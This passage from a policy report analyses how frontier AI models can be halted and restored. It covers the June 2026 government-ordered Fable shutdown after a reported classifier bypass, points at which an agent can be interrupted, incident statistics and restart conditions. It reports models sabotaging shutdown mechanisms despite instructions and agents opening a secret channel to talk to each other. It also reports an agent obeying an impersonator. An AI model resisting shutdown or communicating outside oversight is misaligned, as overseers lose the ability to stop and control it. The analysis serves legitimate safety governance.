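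Ninety days is far too long when a model is helping an attacker, but a law could require an answer within two or three days. It could also keep the evaluator's stop in force until the decider publishes one, up to a fixed time limit. The decider could still reject the finding, and one determined to do so would find some justification. But the answer would include the decider's name and reasons, which a court or legislature could later compare with the evidence. The public version might have to leave out details that would help attackers.

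People other than evaluators could also have the power to start a short halt. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the US government has taken over the development of the most advanced AI, and proposes that any member of the technical staff could halt a training run. The staff member would contact a designated colleague, who would carry out the halt but otherwise stay away from the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might have to justify the halt to the project's risk and compliance teams within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, the case would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume.

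Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that someone might use this power to sabotage the project. One alternative is to let staff only request a pause, which others would have to review quickly, but that might be too slow if the danger developed within minutes. Requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour instead limits the damage. If each of 500 employees had a 1 per cent chance of causing a needless one-hour pause in a given year, the project would lose about five hours a year.

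Those hours would matter more for a deployed model. Pausing a training run delays some colleagues, but shutting down a public model at night may cut off an emergency call centre. A company could therefore let any employee freeze a new feature or one suspicious account for an hour, and require the manager on duty to approve anything wider. It could give embedded evaluators the same right by contract, since they already work beside those employees.

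## How a halt is carried out and lifted

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models already in use. Anthropic shut both down for everyone, then restored them about two and a half weeks later. The government and Anthropic had no agreed procedure for either step, so they had to work one out while the models were off.

### From release to shutdown in three days

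Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Like the later 5.2 versions, they shared one underlying model. Fable, the public product, had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous.

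According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, were stress-testing Fable that week. They found a way past the classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that their technique led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Nolan (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday, and that officials also feared unauthorised Chinese access to the model. Digital Today (2026), citing Politico, describes an emergency meeting that included the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff.

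Accounts of Friday differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company says the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials the fault was limited and specific.

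The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed it came from the Commerce Department. The order covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

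### What each side said about the danger

The letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic said that night that it had received only verbal evidence of a bypass, which essentially meant asking the model to read particular code and fix any flaws. It objected that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, that other public models could find them without a bypass, and that nobody had shown it a bypass that led to harm. It argued that regulators would stop almost all new frontier models if they applied the same standard to every company.

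*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both sides had shown a bypass that could help make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to repair the fault or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only after the company refused. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials also claimed Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity.

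Both sides may have been describing the same result. Attackers can develop code that exploits a flaw into a weapon, but defenders also write such code to find out whether the flaw matters. The danger therefore depended on how much Fable added to what attackers could already do. Anthropic later tested other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

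This is good evidence that the demonstration itself gave attackers little, although it comes from the company that wanted its product back. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because Amazon's researchers had used it to find simple flaws and someone else might have used it to find serious ones. Evaluators could have settled the question by trying the technique on harder targets.

In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz concluded that there had been no real bypass, only a request to fix code. He still thought that Anthropic should have taken Fable down, and that the White House needs the power to demand this in an emergency. These views are compatible because, even if officials who warn of a national security threat may be wrong, a company may do less damage by suspending a model for a day than by assuming they are wrong and leaving it running.

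### Export controls as an off switch

The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely used the Export Administration Regulations, which restrict exports of sensitive goods and technology. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. This would explain why the order covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

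Whether the rules allow an order this broad depends on what they treat as the export. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

| What the government might control | How well export law fits | Whom it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Best, because the weights are the technology itself | Mainly foreign staff, since the weights never leave Anthropic's servers |
| Dangerous answers | Arguable, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items such as hacking software | Foreign users who could obtain such answers |
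| Any use of the running model | Doubtful, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software | All foreign users |

The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it. To justify barring all foreign users, the Commerce Department would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous answers, a point on which the two sides disagreed. Controlling the weights instead might have kept some of Anthropic's own researchers from accessing the model they needed to repair.

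Rozenshtein finds the legal authority plausible but wants Congress to create a framework with clear standards. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. Neither fact proves that the order was a punishment, but a law written for halting AI models would have required officials to give reasons that a court could check.

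### The repair and the staged return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the reported technique, and says the classifier blocks it in more than 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable's users see a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

A persistent attacker could still get through. If 1 per cent of attempts succeeded, 100 independent attempts would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Anthropic argues that the few responses that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. Repeated attempts also give the company more chances to notice the account.

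Researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This finding supports the decision to restore the model but makes the original suspension harder to understand.

The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day, citing an unnamed source, that the limits on Fable might end within a week. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's own services. Access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms was to follow as quickly as possible.

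At the same time, Anthropic announced that it would give officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It did not say whether the government had made these commitments a condition of Fable's return. If it had, the government used a fault in one model to gain influence over future models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce".

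### Who did the three jobs

Amazon's researchers produced the first evidence, government officials decided on the halt, and Anthropic carried it out. These roles overlapped, because Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, and its chief executive took the finding to officials privately. Nobody published an account covering how often the technique worked, what else it might unlock and how other models compared.

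Anthropic disputed the evidence while carrying out the order, and because it could not sort users by nationality, the halt was much wider than the order required. Afterwards it built the fix, ran the published comparison with other models and announced the government testers' conclusions. The public therefore learned most of what it knows about the danger from the company that had been selling the model. CAISI could have published a short finding of its own without revealing how to repeat the bypass.

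Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. These are useful questions for a finding, but adding up the scores could mislead. A request to "fix this code" is easy to make, but the bypass adds almost no danger if every rival model gives the same answer. The waterworks attack would score low for breadth because it works on one kind of target, but it could still cut off a city's water supply.

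### Six places to stop an agent

Halting a chatbot mostly means people stop getting answers. An agent is harder to halt because it acts through tools such as email, a web browser or a company's database. The model writes an instruction, and an ordinary program carries it out. Perez identifies six places where someone can interrupt this process.

| Where to stop the agent | Who usually controls it | What can continue |
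|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's developer | Instructions the model has already given |
| The program's connections to tools | The business using the agent | The program, which may try another tool or route |
| The server running the program | That business or its cloud provider | The model, and any copy of the program started elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The model's developer | The program, and any tool requests already sent |
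| The computer chips | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls cover buying them and not running them |
| The power supply | The electricity company or data centre | Everything outside the building |

None of these stops undoes what the model has already done, such as sending an email or making a payment. Suppose an attacker's agent, while breaking into the waterworks, copies a script onto a computer there that is timed to open a valve at midnight. If the developer closes the attacker's account an hour later, the model writes nothing more, but the script can still run because it does not need the model. Someone at the waterworks has to find and delete it.

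A halt can also switch off something that was keeping people safe. In July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on the locomotive of a parked oil train and shut the locomotive down, as the railway's instructions directed. The locomotive had been supplying air to the train's brakes. The train rolled downhill into Lac-Mégantic, derailed and killed 47 people. Before shutting down an agent that runs equipment, engineers need to know which safety functions depend on it.

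Some models have also sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a task. In experiments Perez cites, certain models did this in up to 97 per cent of runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Such tests are artificial, and a more realistic one found resistance in about 16 per cent of cases. Either figure is a good reason not to rely on telling the model to stop. The operator can instead revoke the agent's passwords or close its connections, which works whatever the model writes, as long as the agent cannot reach those controls.

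Agents can also obey too readily. One agent shut itself down, deleted its files and gave administrator rights to a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. A stop command therefore needs a check on who sent it.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. Perez treats that channel as another place to intervene. The victim of an attack may also be able to stop it sooner than the developer can. Hugging Face ended the attack with its own defences before anyone had worked out where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its agents four days later.

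If a developer has released a model's weights, anyone with a copy controls the first four places in the table, and the developer cannot cut off that copy. A halt would then have to be made through the chips or the electricity, which belong to other people, and an authority would first have to find the right machine.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, assessed ways of keeping control over copies of a model. They judged that limiting the release of weights faced no technical obstacle, but that there were not even working prototypes of models that run only on particular hardware or models that nobody can retrain for dangerous work. They argue that governments must build the means to halt AI before they need them, because the will to halt is of little use if the model has already spread.

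### What stopped 241 harmful systems

Perez's incident study draws on the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop the method. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then separately classified the other 1,400, using the same reports, by whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system and, if nothing had, whether anything could have. When the two models disagreed, Perez settled the case personally or by rules fixed beforehand. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

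Nobody stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or 80 per cent. The other 241 ended in various ways.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company or other private body withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical control stopped it automatically | 32 |

The 80 per cent figure is less alarming than it looks, because Perez did not count a withdrawal as stopping the system if it came after the harm was complete. For example, a shopping mall took its security robots off patrol within days of one running into a small child, but this counts as a case in which nobody stopped the system. The database also tends to miss dangers that someone quietly stopped in time.

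Perez judged that in 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing, usually legal or institutional authority. Authority was the missing element in 92 per cent of these cases involving economic harm, 83 per cent of those involving harmful information and 20 per cent of those involving physical harm. The figure for agents was 14 per cent, based on only 35 cases, so most of those cases lacked a technical means of stopping the agent. Agents were stopped in 32 per cent of incidents, compared with 18 per cent for systems that did not act for themselves.

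The finding about missing authority is fragile. The two models agreed in only 60 per cent of incidents on whether a stop had been possible. The finding also depends on Perez's rule that deepfakes and similar content lack legal authority, which Claude referred to in 331 of the 506 cases in this category. On the extreme assumption that all 331 were technical gaps instead, the share lacking authority would fall from 80 to 28 per cent.

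### Choosing the narrowest halt that works

A halt should be wide enough to stop the danger and no wider. The June order did not clearly fit the fault that prompted it. The reported technique would have worked for Americans too, so barring foreign nationals would have left it open to many people. It was a way around Fable's classifiers, so it gave no obvious reason to suspend Mythos, whose users already had fewer restrictions. Both choices make more sense if officials were mainly worried about Chinese access. Because officials published no reasons, outsiders cannot judge whether a narrower order would have been enough.

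Regulators of other technologies have used both narrow and broad measures. In 2023, Tesla recalled about two million American cars over a driver-assistance feature. The cars stayed on the road and received a software update with new warnings and restrictions. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the suspension because the government had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued a second order with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

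A broad halt can still be right at first, when nobody knows how far a fault extends. Suppose shutting down a whole model does 10 units of harm a day, while blocking one add-on does 1. If there is a 20 per cent chance that attackers have another way in, which would cause 100 units of harm a day, the expected harm under the narrow block is 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 21 units a day. That is more than 10, so the full shutdown is better. If a day of testing cuts the chance to 2 per cent, the expected harm falls to 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3, and the authority should switch to the narrow block. A broad order therefore needs an early date for reviewing its scope.

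### Protecting users and practising the halt

Many businesses had built Fable into other software. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to such businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, recommends finding every tool that might call the suspended models, including tools that switch automatically to the newest version. It also warns that a supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the customer intervenes. A business that moves to another model may need to check its contracts, data-handling rules and industry regulations.

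Those customers could fall back on Opus 4.8. If the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, they would have needed another company's model or a way to work without one. Perez wants the law to require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going during any interruption, enough to sort emergency patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. The authority that orders the halt would also need a backup plan, in case its own staff depend on the model.

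People also need to practise. In February 2026, a man became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston. Passengers walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding passengers to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents don't prove that the campaign worked, but such a campaign costs little to try.

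A developer could practise a halt by cutting off a test account at an inconvenient hour. Staff would find out who has the authority to act, how long each cloud platform takes to respond and whether requests still get through. A call centre that uses the model could switch to its fallback during the same exercise and then switch back. In June, according to Anthropic's source, the government asked for a shutdown within 90 minutes, but users kept access to Fable for more than four and a half hours after the formal order arrived. Lawyers may have needed some of that time. If the procedure had been practised, both sides would at least have known what deadline was realistic.

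### When a halted model may return

A restart condition is what someone must show before a halted model may return to service. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration lifted its ban on the Boeing 737 MAX after 20 months, once it had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. It set no return date, and airlines did not have to wait for the accident investigations to finish. Perez found no AI law or standard that specifies who may allow a halted system to return, or on what evidence.

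The developer should normally have to show that the fault has been repaired, because the developer knows the system and can change it. An evaluator with no stake in the model's revenue should then test the repair, and whoever ordered the halt should decide whether to lift the halt. The developer should not have to prove that the model is free of every danger, which no developer could do for any model.

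Restarting a model should usually require more evidence than halting it, partly for statistical reasons. In the waterworks example, six successes in 20 attempts were enough to show that the attack worked. If the institute makes another 20 attempts after the repair and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Bringing that limit below 1 per cent would again take 299 failures in a row. The institute should also vary the attack, because a filter that recognises one set of words may miss another. There is usually more time for these tests than before the halt, although users go without the model in the meantime.

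If an evaluator shows that the original evidence for a halt was wrong, the model should return without further conditions. A developer cannot repair a fault that does not exist, and requiring proof of safety would make a mistaken suspension permanent. In June, Anthropic argued that the reported technique was harmless and also trained a classifier to block it. The government never explained which of these persuaded it. If the technique was harmless, the classifier now interrupts programmers' work for very little benefit.

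A staged return can reveal problems that tests miss. In the waterworks case, the developer could restore the add-on to a few vetted customers, watch for attempts to repeat the attack, and expand access if the block held. It should decide beforehand what would make it withdraw the add-on again. However, these customers may never try the attack, so a first week without problems is only weak evidence that the repair works.

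Perez proposes that emergency orders expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. Each order would also specify the conditions for a restart and who may certify that the developer has met them. Expiry protects a company from an order that officials have forgotten or can no longer justify, but the model may still be faulty when the order expires. If the June order had expired after 14 days, like a temporary restraining order, Anthropic could have brought Fable back on 26 June, perhaps before the new classifier was ready. The government would have had to show a judge its evidence by then or leave the decision to the company.

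An authority can avoid this all-or-nothing choice by giving different parts of an order different time limits. In the waterworks case, the shutdown of the whole model might expire after three days and the block on the add-on after a month. If the authority had not acted by then, the block would lapse too, but the developer could keep it in place. The developer would know about the attack, and would have to answer for the consequences if it removed the block without repairing the fault.
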